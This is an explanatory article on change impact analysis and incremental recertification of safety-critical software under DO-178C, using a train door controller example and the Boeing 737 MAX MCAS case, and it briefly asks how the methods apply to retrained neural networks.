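# Change impact analysis and incremental recertification in safety-critical software, and whether they work for neural networks

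## What a software change does to existing safety evidence

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces, apply a car's brakes or keep a train's doors shut. Before such a program enters service, its developers must collect evidence that it is safe enough, and in many cases a regulator or an independent assessor must accept that evidence. This acceptance, called certification, applies to one particular version of the software. The developers eventually change that version, for example because a user has found a fault or a supplier has stopped making a sensor, and part of the evidence then describes only the old version.

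Repeating all the safety work after a change would avoid having to judge which existing evidence still holds, but it is expensive. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for up to two thirds of the total cost of software, and retesting for up to half the cost of maintenance. Assuming that a small change will have a small effect is cheaper but risky. *Impact Analysis* (Jönsson and Lindvall, 2005) reports that some of the most expensive programming errors known in 1983 each involved changing a single digit in a previously correct program.

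Before changing certified software, engineers carry out a change impact analysis, a documented study of what the change would affect and which verification they must repeat. If the regulator accepts the analysis, it assesses only the change and its effects, and the rest of the earlier approval stands. This is called incremental recertification. The details differ between the standards for aircraft (DO-178C), cars (ISO 26262) and trains (EN 50716), but the basic ideas are the same.

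### What the evidence consists of

Engineers on a safety-critical project write down what the whole system must do, derive requirements for the software from that, draw up a design, write the code and test it. Colleagues review the product of each stage and record what they found. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains how such records add up to a case for safety by reconstructing the argument that the aircraft standard leaves implicit.

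For software of fairly low criticality, the argument rests on two premises: that the software requirements correctly refine what the system needs from the software, and that the compiled program satisfies those requirements. Both are necessary because a program that meets badly derived requirements can still do the wrong thing. Narrower claims support the second premise, for example that the program is compatible with the computer that will run it, and each claim is backed by particular records, such as test procedures, test results and trace data. Holloway and Graydon separate this argument from one about confidence, which concerns whether the planning, checking and record-keeping were good enough for anyone to rely on the records.

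A test result applies to one compiled program on one computer. When a programmer edits the code, the result remains true of the old program, but someone has to decide whether it still supports the claim about the new one. A review of the requirements, however, remains fully valid as long as the requirements and the system around them have not changed.

Engineers measure a change against a baseline, which is a released, recorded version of the software and its evidence. NASA's configuration management guidance describes a baseline as the documentation and software that make up an item at a given point in its life cycle. The baseline represents the currently approved configuration, and people can generally alter it only through a formal change procedure, according to *Configuration Management*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers. If the baseline omits the compiler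 settings or a configuration file, engineers cannot later establish whether they changed.

Within the baseline, traceability connects the pieces. It consists of recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that realise and check it, and back again. NASA's *SWE-052*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, obliges managers of the more critical projects to maintain links in both directions between

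- higher-level requirements and software requirements,
- software requirements and the hazards of the system,
- software requirements and design components,
- design components and code,
- software requirements and the tests or other checks that verify them,
- software requirements and recorded defects.

In a small project the links may fit in a spreadsheet. A requirement can lead to several tests, and a test can serve several requirements. An engineer who reads the table forwards can find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, which show up as empty cells. Reading it backwards can reveal an "orphan", such as a piece of code with no parent in the design. The team then has to decide whether it needs the orphan and, if so, add the missing requirement. When a requirement changes, the engineer can use the same table to look up the code and tests that depend on it.

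How much evidence a project must produce depends on how bad a failure would be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, distinguishes failures with no safety effect from minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic ones. Standards turn such a scale into integrity levels, which are grades of required rigour. Aircraft software has levels A, the strictest, to E. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls as an example of level A, braking of level B, flight management of level C, maintenance recorders of level D and in-flight entertainment of level E. The aircraft software standard sets no objectives for level E. Trains use safety integrity levels (SIL), which in the general industrial standard IEC 61508 run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest (Johnson, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*). The automotive version, ASIL, runs from A to D, with D the strictest,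 so its letters run in the opposite order to those for aircraft.

A change can move software from one level to another. NASA's *SWE-080*, on tracking and evaluating changes, warns that modifying hardware or software may change what a program does and make it safety-critical when it was not before. The old evidence may then still be true but no longer sufficient.

### From a changed item to a list of tests

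Arnold and Bohner (1993), in *Impact Analysis*, define impact analysis as identifying what to modify to accomplish a change, or identifying the change's potential consequences. They distinguish three sets of items. The starting impact set contains what engineers initially think the change affects. Engineers then trace the consequences of changing those items to produce the estimated impact set. The actual impact set contains what they had to modify by the time the change was complete. In safety work, "impact set" refers to the estimated set, which lists all requirements, code, tests and documents that the change may affect.

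As a procedure, change impact analysis looks like this:

1. Compare the proposed version with the baseline and identify every item that differs.
2. From each of those items, follow the links outward to whatever relies on it, then to whatever relies on that, until no new items turn up.
3. Write down everything reached. This is the impact set.
4. For each item in the set, choose the reviews, analyses and tests to repeat, and justify keeping the old results for everything outside it.

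Two kinds of link matter in step 2. Jönsson and Lindvall distinguish traceability analysis, which uses relationships that people recorded during development, from dependency analysis, which extracts relationships from the source code, such as which functions use a given variable. A tool can extract these dependencies, but it cannot determine from source code alone which hazard a function guards against. The engineer needs the trace links for that. They also distinguish two kinds of indirect effect. Engineers must prevent side effects, which are unintended behaviour, but they can only find and allow for ripple effects, which follow from the structure of the system.

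Arnold and Bohner want the estimated set to contain the actual set and be only a little larger. If the actual set is larger than the estimate, the engineers have missed something. An estimate that covers the whole system is little help in planning, though it may be correct if every part of the system depends on every other part.

Consider a small controller for the doors of a train. It has five functions and ten tests.

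| Function | Relies on | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| F1: read speed | – | none of its own |
| F2: filter speed | F1 | none of its own |
| F3: lock doors | F2 | 4 |
| F4: show speed | F2 | 3 |
| F5: log events | – | 3 |

F1 reads a noisy wheel sensor and F2 smooths the readings. F3 uses the smoothed speed to keep the doors locked while the train moves, and F4 shows it to the driver. F5 keeps a record of events for later inspection. The tests of F3 and F4 also exercise F1 and F2.

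Suppose an engineer changes F2 so that it averages over more readings. The impact set contains F2, along with F3 and F4, which rely on it, and the requirements and tests for all three. Nothing relies on F3 or F4, so the search stops there. F1 stays out because it does not rely on F2. The engineer repeats the reviews of F2 and reruns 4 + 3 = 7 of the 10 tests, while the three log tests keep their old results. A change to F1, which F2 relies on, would require rerunning the same seven tests, and a change to F4 alone would require only three.

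### When it is safe to leave a test out

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests to find out whether a change broke something that used to work. An engineer who skips three of ten tests saves time, but needs a reason to believe that none of the three would have failed. In the 1990s Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold made this requirement precise by defining a test selection method as "safe" if it omits no existing test that could reveal a fault caused by the change.

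Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, arrive at this by way of three classes of test. The tests one would like to select are the fault-revealing ones, on which the new program fails. No general procedure can pick out exactly these. A wider class consists of the modification-revealing tests, on which the old and new programs produce different outputs. No procedure can identify exactly these either. Wider still is the class of modification-traversing tests, which execute new or altered code, or which used to execute code that the programmer has since deleted. Under suitable assumptions, and once the engineers have set aside tests that no longer apply, each class contains the one before it:

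fault-revealing ⊆ modification-revealing ⊆ modification-traversing

A method that selects every modification-traversing test also selects every test that could reveal a fault. Identifying exactly which tests are modification-traversing is still intractable in general, but an algorithm can include all of them by selecting a few extra tests.

Rothermel and Harrold's 1997 algorithm chooses which tests to rerun after a change by comparing control flow graphs, in which each program statement is a node and each possible step from one statement to the next is an edge. It uses a record of which edges each test followed in the old program. The algorithm walks through the old and new graphs together from their entry points, and wherever matching edges lead to different statements, it selects every test that followed that edge. Rothermel and Harrold proved that, under their stated conditions, this selection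 is safe, meaning that it leaves out no existing test that could reveal a fault in the new program. It may include tests that cannot fail, which takes extra time but loses no evidence. Rerunning every test is also safe, so selection is worthwhile only if it takes less time than running the tests it leaves out.

The proof depends on three assumptions, and the door controller shows what each of them means.

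Selecting tests by whether their output changes requires the old program to have passed every test. If one of the locking tests had failed on the baseline and a manager had waived the failure, the new program could fail in the same way. Because the output would be unchanged, the method could leave that test out.

Engineers must also recognise obsolete tests. If the doors used to lock above 5 km/h and must now lock above 3 km/h, a test that passes only if the doors are unlocked at 4 km/h will fail a correct program unless it is updated.

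The remaining assumption, which Rothermel and Harrold call controlled regression testing, is the most demanding. It requires everything that might influence the output, apart from the code, to be the same as when the old program ran the test. They concede that this is not always practical. If a team moves a program to a computer with less memory, a test that never runs the changed code may still fail. Timing, random behaviour and interaction with the outside world also make the condition hard to meet.

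Even when all three hold, safety in this sense covers only tests that already exist. A filter that averages over more readings reacts later when the train pulls away, so F3 may lock the doors later than before. If none of the four locking tests measures that delay, rerunning them will not reveal it, and someone has to write a new test.

Now suppose the five functions share one processor, which runs them in order every 50 milliseconds. Before the change, they need 45 milliseconds. The new F2 takes 10 milliseconds longer, which brings the total to 55. F5 runs last, so it runs out of time and starts to lose events. F2 and F5 do not call each other, they share no data, and no requirement connects them. An engineer who follows the links will therefore leave out the three tests that could reveal the fault. The processor time available to F5 was one of the things that had to stay the same, but the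 change reduced it. All ten tests are needed, and the log tests must run on the complete controller, because F5 would still pass them if tested on its own.

A tool that records which code each test executes would not necessarily do better. On the complete controller, F2 runs in the background of every test, so the tool would select all ten tests to rerun after any change to F2, even a harmless one.

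NASA's guidance deals with this problem by giving up some of the savings in retesting. NASA's *SWE-191*, on regression testing, notes that even minor changes may affect performance when a system is near capacity. It requires engineers to repeat the safety tests after any change to safety-critical code, or to other software on the same platform. On the door controller, they would have to repeat the four locking tests after a small correction to the log, although no link leads from F5 to F3. NASA's guidance on tracking changes goes further and calls for the full set of regression tests after a change to safety-critical software. The main alternative is partitioning, which uses hardware and software measures to stop one program from disturbing another's memory, timing or communication.

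### Software that comes from training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody wrote by hand. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by its own set of numbers, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers set the weights by training the network. They run it on many examples, measure its errors, and use an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Retraining repeats this process, usually with new examples, starting either from the existing weights or from scratch. The code that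 does the calculations can stay exactly the same.

Suppose the train's builder adds a neural network that decides from camera images whether a doorway is clear, and the assessor approves it based on ten thousand test images. A year later, the engineers retrain it because it performs badly in snow. They can easily list the changed weights by comparing the network with the baseline. The procedure then requires them to trace each changed item to the requirements and tests that rely on it. Incremental recertification of neural networks depends on whether engineers can do this for weights, or can find another way to show which of the ten thousand old results still count.

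## Aircraft software: change impact analysis under DO-178C

Developers of airborne software usually work to DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. Regulators accept both texts as a way of meeting the law, though neither is itself a law. The US regulator, the FAA, does so in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular known as AC 20-115D. Using the circular is optional, but a company that uses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European regulator, EASA, accepts the two texts in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A company may propose a different method to EASA, provided that it keeps the software equally safe.

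### Software that already has an approval

DO-178C covers updates in section 12.1, on "previously developed software", and has no separate procedure for them. The section applies to changed versions of approved programs and to unchanged programs that a company wants to put to a new use.

Aircraft software is routinely modified, for example when an airline reports a fault or a customer wants a new function. After programmers edit the code, engineers review the safety assessment in case the edit changes how bad a failure could be. They use trace links, data flow, execution order and timing to find which other parts of the program the edit affects, then re-verify those parts along with the edited ones.

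Moving an unmodified program to another aircraft can also undermine its evidence. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003), written for the agency's own staff, gives the example of an air data computer, which calculates height and speed from air pressure. Suppose one is moved from piston-engined aircraft that fly below 14,500 feet to a business jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The old test results are still true, but the tests may not have included the low pressures at the new altitude.

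The tools or the computer can also change while the program stays the same. A new compiler, or the old one with different settings, may translate the same source code into different object code, the instructions that the processor runs. The applicant (the company seeking approval) then cannot rely on tests of the old object code. When the processor changes, engineers have to rerun the tests that exercise software and hardware together.

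Many programs in service are older than DO-178C. RTCA published earlier versions of the standard in 1982, 1985 and 1992, and AC 20-115D adds a flow chart for changing or reusing software that the FAA approved under them. The applicant first reviews the program's service record and plans how to resolve any safety problems found there, then checks whether the old software level is strict enough for the new installation. Software that met Level 2 of the 1985 version, for example, now qualifies for levels B, C and D, but not A. In 2003 the FAA accepted such software only for level C and below, unless further analysis supported a higher level.

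If the level is sufficient and the program needs no changes, the original approval can stand. If it does need changes, the FAA asks for a change impact analysis that establishes their extent, their effects and the verification they require. The applicant carries out that verification and summarises the analysis in either the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which it agrees with the regulator, or the Software Accomplishment Summary, which is the closing report.

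The applicant may make the change under the old version of the standard only if it still has the original plans, processes and development environment in usable condition, and it cannot claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. If it uses a newer technique such as model-based development, the FAA must have accepted its process for that technique on an earlier project. A company that has kept its compiler and test equipment in working order can therefore still correct a program from the 1990s under the 1992 rules. Otherwise it must bring its processes up to DO-178C before making the change.

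### What the analysis contains

The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (AC 00-69, 2017) lists the contents of a change impact analysis in about a page. The FAA states that the list is best practice, not guidance, so it has less weight than AC 20-115D.

The analysis identifies the released baseline on which the engineers will build the new version. It summarises the changes and their effects, and describes the problem reports that the new version will resolve and any related change requests. A reviewer can check the edits against this record, and someone has to explain any difference from the baseline that no report or request accounts for. The analysis also lists new functions, including functions to be activated, which may already be in the program but switched off.

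The FAA then lists eight kinds of change that the analysis should address where they apply. The table gives an example of how each can undermine existing evidence.

| Kind of change | Example of its effect on old evidence |
|---|---|
| Software level | A stricter level demands reviews that nobody carried out |
| Development or verification environment | A new test bench simulates a sensor differently |
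| Software processes | A shorter review checklist omits something the old one covered |
| Tools | A new compiler version produces different object code |
| Processor, other hardware and their interfaces | Timing measurements describe the old processor |
| Configuration data | A setting switches on a function that has never run in service |
| Software interfaces, inputs and outputs | A signal arrives half as often as the receiving program expects |
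| Requirements, design, architecture and code | A test checks behaviour that the new requirement forbids |

A company can make most of these changes without editing any source code. Rothermel and Harrold proved that some tests can safely be left out if everything except the code stays the same, and engineers can use the FAA's list to check that condition item by item.

The FAA adds that, for requirements, design, architecture and code, engineers should consider the items the change affects as well as those they modified. The change impact analysis describes the impact on each applicable item and identifies the work needed to satisfy DO-178C and keep the system safe.

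Configuration data resembles the weights of a neural network. DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a file that influences a program's behaviour without altering its executable code. An airline might use one to tell the software which engines an aircraft has. Engineers may verify the file separately from the code only if they have shown that the code correctly handles every file of the permitted form, and if they can verify all the behaviour that the file produces. That is feasible for a few dozen options. Changing a network's weights file also leaves the code unchanged, but engineers cannot test the code with every possible set of weights, and verifying the behaviour that one set produces is the main difficulty.

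### How the trace chain sets the amount of retesting

Airborne software has two levels of requirements. Engineers develop high-level requirements from the system requirements, then refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. The trace chain continues through source code and object code to the tests. According to the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), FAA staff reviewing a project can follow a sample of requirements down this chain to the test results.

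The software level determines how much of the chain the applicant must verify. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D, where its effects would be minor.

| Step | Level A | Level D |
|---|---|---|
| System to high-level requirements | Review | Review |
| High-level to low-level requirements | Review | None required |
| Low-level requirements to source code | Review | None required |
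| Source code to object code | Verify any instructions that the compiler added | None required |
| Tests against high-level requirements | Yes, including abnormal inputs | Yes, including abnormal inputs |
| Tests against low-level requirements | Yes, including abnormal inputs | None required |
| Measuring which code the tests exercised | Yes, by the strictest criterion | None required |

Suppose a program warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. It sounds an alarm when the landing gear is not down and the aircraft is below 500 feet. Engineers want it to sound earlier as well, whenever the gear is not down and the pilots have set the flaps for landing.

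At level A, the edit affects every row of the table. Engineers review the new high-level requirement against the system requirement, the low-level requirements against the high-level one, and the code against the low-level requirements. Someone other than the author must do many of these checks. The engineers rerun the affected tests at both levels of requirement, write new ones for the flap condition, and measure again how much of the code the tests exercise. At level D, they review the new high-level requirement and test the finished program against it, but the standard does not require anyone to review the edited line. The FAA does not count the source code and design description of level D software as part of the approved design.

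Level D's lighter rules make it harder to justify skipping tests after a change. A level A project has recorded which low-level requirements, code and tests belong together, so its engineers can argue that an edit to the gear warning does not affect the fuel display. A level D project may have only a link from each high-level requirement to its tests. Its engineers have fewer tests to rerun but less information about which ones they can skip, so it may be sensible to run them all.

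### Why a local edit reopens coupling and coverage

The gear warning now uses the flap position, which another component calculates. This couples the two components, even though nobody edited the flap component. DO-178C distinguishes data coupling, where a component depends on data that it does not fully control, from control coupling, where one component influences whether, when or how another runs. At levels A, B and C, the applicant must show that its tests have exercised both kinds of coupling. The FAA stresses that data coupling analysis and control coupling analysis differ in type and purpose, and that the applicant needs both. They are easier if the designers have already specified the interfaces and dependencies between components.

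For data coupling, an engineer checks what the flap component sends and whether the warning component handles it correctly. If a flap sensor fails, the flap component may send a code meaning "unknown", and the warning component could process it as a flap angle. For control coupling, the engineer checks the order of execution. If the warning component runs before the flap component in each cycle, it uses the previous cycle's flap position. That delay may be harmless for an alarm, but someone has to decide whether it is. Tests of the warning component alone would not reveal either problem if the tester supplies a valid, current flap position.

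Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The gear warning makes a decision from two conditions before the edit and from three after it:

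old: warn = gear not down AND below 500 feet

new: warn = gear not down AND (below 500 feet OR landing flaps)

| Test | Gear not down | Below 500 feet | Landing flaps | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | alarm | alarm |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | silent | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | silent | alarm |

Tests 1 to 3 give full MC/DC for the old decision. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear and have different results, which shows that the gear affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for height. After the edit, all three tests still pass, and the decision is still true in some and false in others, which is enough for level B. But no pair shows that the flaps affect the decision. If the programmer had connected the flap signal wrongly, so that it always read "no", the three tests would still pass. Test 4 differs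 from test 3 only in the flaps, and adding it restores full MC/DC.

The criterion is demanding, but it does not require testing every combination of condition values. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests suffice here. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, and eleven tests can be enough.

Under DO-178C, engineers should derive tests from the requirements and use coverage to find what those tests missed. A gap in coverage may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. In the example, a new requirement for the flaps should have led to test 4 anyway, even at level D. If it did not, measuring coverage gives engineers a second chance to notice the missing test. They therefore need to measure coverage again after an edit, even when all the old tests pass.

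Repeating all of this for every affected component would be expensive. For older programs that an applicant modified and moved to a new type of aircraft, the FAA's 2003 order distinguished changed components from those that were only affected. An affected but unchanged component might not need its internal coverage measured again, since its code was the same as before. The applicant still had to show that tests covered the component's coupling with other components and the requirements of the affected functions. In the gear example, this would apply to a component that reads the alarm signal and turns down the cabin announcements.

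### Major and minor changes

Under US regulation 14 CFR 21.93, a change to an aircraft's approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. "Minor" and "major" describe the change, not the severity of a failure, so a change to level A software can be minor. The company that holds the design approval can generally have a minor change approved by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the FAA any data. For a major change, the company must submit its evidence to the FAA, which may delegate part of the work to authorised engineers, often the company's own employees.

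A regulation that begins with weight and balance gives little help with software. The 2003 order filled the gap by using the change impact analysis to classify changes. It was more prescriptive than AC 00-69. Where AC 00-69 lists things that may have changed, the order told engineers which analyses to perform. They were to examine

- the trace links between requirements, design, code and tests,
- spare memory and spare processor time,
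- the flow of data and of control, and the inputs and outputs,
- the development environment,
- operating characteristics such as filters and limits,
- mandatory maintenance tasks,
- the partitions between programs.

The order also gave numerical thresholds for some warning signs. A change might harm safety if it left less than 5 percent of memory spare, less than 10 percent of the available time, or less than 5 percent of the margin for input and output. A change might also harm safety if engineers had to redo more than half of the coverage analysis for data and control coupling. The FAA presented these figures as examples and did not derive them. The train door controller described earlier was already at the 10 percent limit before its filter changed, so an engineer checking spare time would have seen the overrun that the trace links did not show.

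The FAA also did not allow applicants to call a change minor based on how few lines of code it touched. Changes that might qualify as minor included a new gain (the factor by which a controller multiplies a signal) within an already tested range, a different format for maintenance information, an added output, or another choice from a set of approved options. The exception did not apply if the system had caused trouble in service or if its use had changed.

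The applicant proposed whether to classify a change as major or minor, under an FAA-approved procedure or case by case. Once the FAA agreed that a change was minor, the applicant could proceed without further oversight, but still had to document and verify the change. Nobody was to install the equipment on an aircraft in flight service until the FAA or its delegate had agreed. For a major change, the FAA or its delegate reviewed the applicant's strategy at the start and checked at the end that the closing report recorded the results.

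The chapter is no longer in force, because the FAA deleted chapters 5 to 16 of the order when it issued revision 8110.49A in March 2018. The FAA explained that their topics were now covered in AC 20-115D or AC 00-69, or had been removed. AC 00-69 keeps a shorter version of the advice on what an impact analysis should contain. Neither circular includes the numerical margins, the examples of minor changes or the procedure for agreeing on a classification. DO-178C still requires engineers to check timing and memory when they review source code at levels A to C. But if an applicant and a regulator disagree about how much spare time is enough, they can no longer use the order to settle it.

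EASA's rule 21.A.91 defines a minor change in nearly the same way as the US regulation. An approved design organisation (a company whose engineering system EASA has assessed) can classify changes and approve minor ones itself. EASA approves most major changes, but it can let experienced organisations approve some familiar kinds. EASA's guidance is more specific about software than the US regulation. A change to the executable code of level A or B software is normally major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. Correcting a single comparison in a level A program would therefore normally be a major change in Europe, while its classification under the US definition would depend on how the correction affects the aircraft.

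A separate rule, the changed product rule (14 CFR 21.101), determines which edition of the airworthiness regulations a changed aircraft must meet. By default, it is the edition in force when the company applies for approval of the change. The rule allows older regulations if the change is not "significant", for areas that the change does not affect, or where newer requirements would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. EASA has a similar rule.

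The changed product rule applies the logic of incremental recertification to a whole aircraft, since the parts a change doesn't affect can keep their old basis of approval. The threshold for a significant change is high. Replacing a cockpit's mechanical instruments with integrated electronic displays can qualify, but a software correction seldom does, even when it counts as a major change. Old approvals can therefore remain in use for decades. In 2017, for example, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

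### Whether DO-178C is about to change

RTCA and EUROCAE are updating several companion documents, but neither has announced a revision of DO-178C. In December 2025 their joint software committee issued EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025), which identifies the documents in the DO-178C family that need updating. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that that committee accepted the plan and lists the documents as DO-330 on software tools, DO-331 on model-based development, and DO-248C, which contains explanations and answers to common questions. EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards* gives target dates of June 2029 for DO-330 and DO-248C, and June 2030 for DO-331.

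The updates could still have minor effects on change impact analysis. A new version of a tool is one of the FAA's eight kinds of change, and AC 00-69 supplements DO-248C's explanation of data and control coupling.

AC 20-115D may change sooner. The FAA (2025) lists it as active but mentions a possible revision in a status report, in connection with DO-395, which covers using commercial and open-source software and taking credit for a program's service history. The committee also plans a later edition of DO-395 that would cover commercial software at levels A and B. When a member of RTCA's management committee asked what regulators thought of this, the FAA's representative said the agency wanted to see the finished document and how industry used it before deciding.

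## The Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A320 flight control changes

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing expanded a flight control function called MCAS, which later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in cruise, and Airbus found that a recent version of the aircraft's flight control software was vulnerable to radiation. Regulators had approved both aircraft with the changed software, which raises the question of what a change impact analysis should have caught.

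### MCAS as Boeing first assessed it

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. Boeing found early on that the new engines would probably make the aircraft's handling fall short of the regulations in some manoeuvres, such as tight turns at high speed. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), by Indonesia's transport safety investigators, explains that MCAS activates only in manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor measures a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

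Pilots control pitch mainly with the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. If they have to keep pulling the column, they can trim the aircraft by using electric switches to move the stabiliser until the force on the column disappears.

In late 2012 Boeing tested in a simulator how dangerous an unwanted MCAS command would be. At that time MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". But the simulator moved the stabiliser without reproducing the angle-of-attack sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not experience the failure's other effects, such as a stall warning that shakes the control column and conflicting speed and height readings.

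The rating also determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. A major hazard did not require a fault tree, which works back from a dangerous outcome to the failures that could cause it, or a failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from each component's failure. KNKT concluded that the second analysis could have exposed a weakness in the design, MCAS's use of only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

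Boeing rated an MCAS failure in less common flight conditions as hazardous, which required a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Boeing assumed a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so MCAS itself could have a failure probability of up to 10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷). In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities objected that the 10⁻³ came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose.

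### A higher limit and a wider speed range

Flight tests showed that the aircraft's behavior was unacceptable when it was close to a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old limit. The high-speed limit stayed almost the same, at 0.65 degrees. The extension changed the software requirements by adding low-speed values to a lookup table.

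MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, which gives the following times:

- Time to reach the old limit: 0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2 seconds
- Movement before the pilot reacts: 4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees
- Time to reach the new limit: 2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds

The old limit would have stopped an unwanted movement before the pilot reacted. Under the new limit, a pilot who took longer than four seconds to react could face more than twice the movement Boeing had allowed for. Using the electric trim switches also reset MCAS, which could then act again five seconds later. If the pilot trimmed back only part of the movement each time, the remainder would add up with every activation.

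Boeing reconsidered the hazard rating after the change but kept it at major. It treated high speed as the critical case, and the limit there had barely changed. This has some physical basis, since a given stabiliser angle produces more force at higher speed. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of the simulator work. According to one passage, Boeing tested the full low-speed movement and rated it minor, but according to another, it never simulated a movement of 2.5 degrees.

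| Assessment | What Boeing did after widening MCAS |
|---|---|
| Hazard rating | Reconsidered it and kept it at major |
| System safety assessment | Did not update it |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Did not update it |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Did not add the low-speed function |
| Crew workload with all the alarms of a failed sensor | Did not assess it fully |
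| Repeated unwanted activation | Discussed it and judged it no worse than a single one |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software version after the high-speed one. Boeing revised the requirements twice more before the FAA certified the aircraft.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. A repair company had miscalibrated it, and the airline's mechanic had not noticed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. MCAS activated repeatedly, and the crew's later trim inputs were too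 short to undo its effect. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short two-handed use. All 189 people on board died.

The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. KNKT calculated that they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, while Boeing had assumed a few seconds. Neither crew knew about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the flight crew manual.

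On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement. The software stayed the same, so safety still depended on pilots recognising the fault in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later.

The change to MCAS was not the only cause. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019) and criticised the airline's maintenance and its pilots (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). But they also found that the higher limit let MCAS move the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

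### What an impact analysis should have caught on the 737 MAX

Boeing's mistake was to change a requirement for MCAS without rechecking the assumptions in its hazard analysis. Investigators did not attribute the crashes to a coding error. MCAS lowered the nose when it received a high angle-of-attack reading, as its requirements specified, so rerunning tests of the code against those requirements would not have revealed the danger.

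Better traceability would have made this harder to miss. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing recorded its assumptions in separate "coordination sheets", with no visible links to the system requirements. It also found no obvious process for checking that the assumptions were still valid. An engineer who followed the links from the new limit might reach the code and its tests, but not the assumption that a pilot would react within four seconds.

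Repeating the 2012 simulator test with the new limit of 2.5 degrees might not have been enough either. If the test left out the stall warning and the conflicting instruments, test pilots who knew what to expect could well have coped, and the rating would have stayed the same. Boeing needed to question the test itself, including whether airline pilots would fully re-trim the aircraft after each activation.

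Engineers can also miss a problem by following links only from a change to the parts it affects. The certification process covered the change and the "areas affected by the change". The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the older 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not cover them. But with MCAS, a sensor fault could move the stabiliser. Such faults were rare but foreseeable. Boeing knew of 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in 17 years of 737 flights, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures. Members of the review team recommended that the FAA also require companies to examine "areas affecting a change".

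The train door controller has the same gap. When the speed filter, F2, changes, the impact set does not include F1, which reads the wheel sensor. Suppose an engineer now uses the filtered speed to apply the brakes as well. F1 is unchanged, but a false reading from it could now stop the train, so someone has to reassess what happens when F1 fails.

The FAA would have had difficulty noticing what Boeing had missed, because the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the older 737. The FAA had also delegated approving MCAS-related safety documents to Boeing's own employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA engineers would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details of MCAS.

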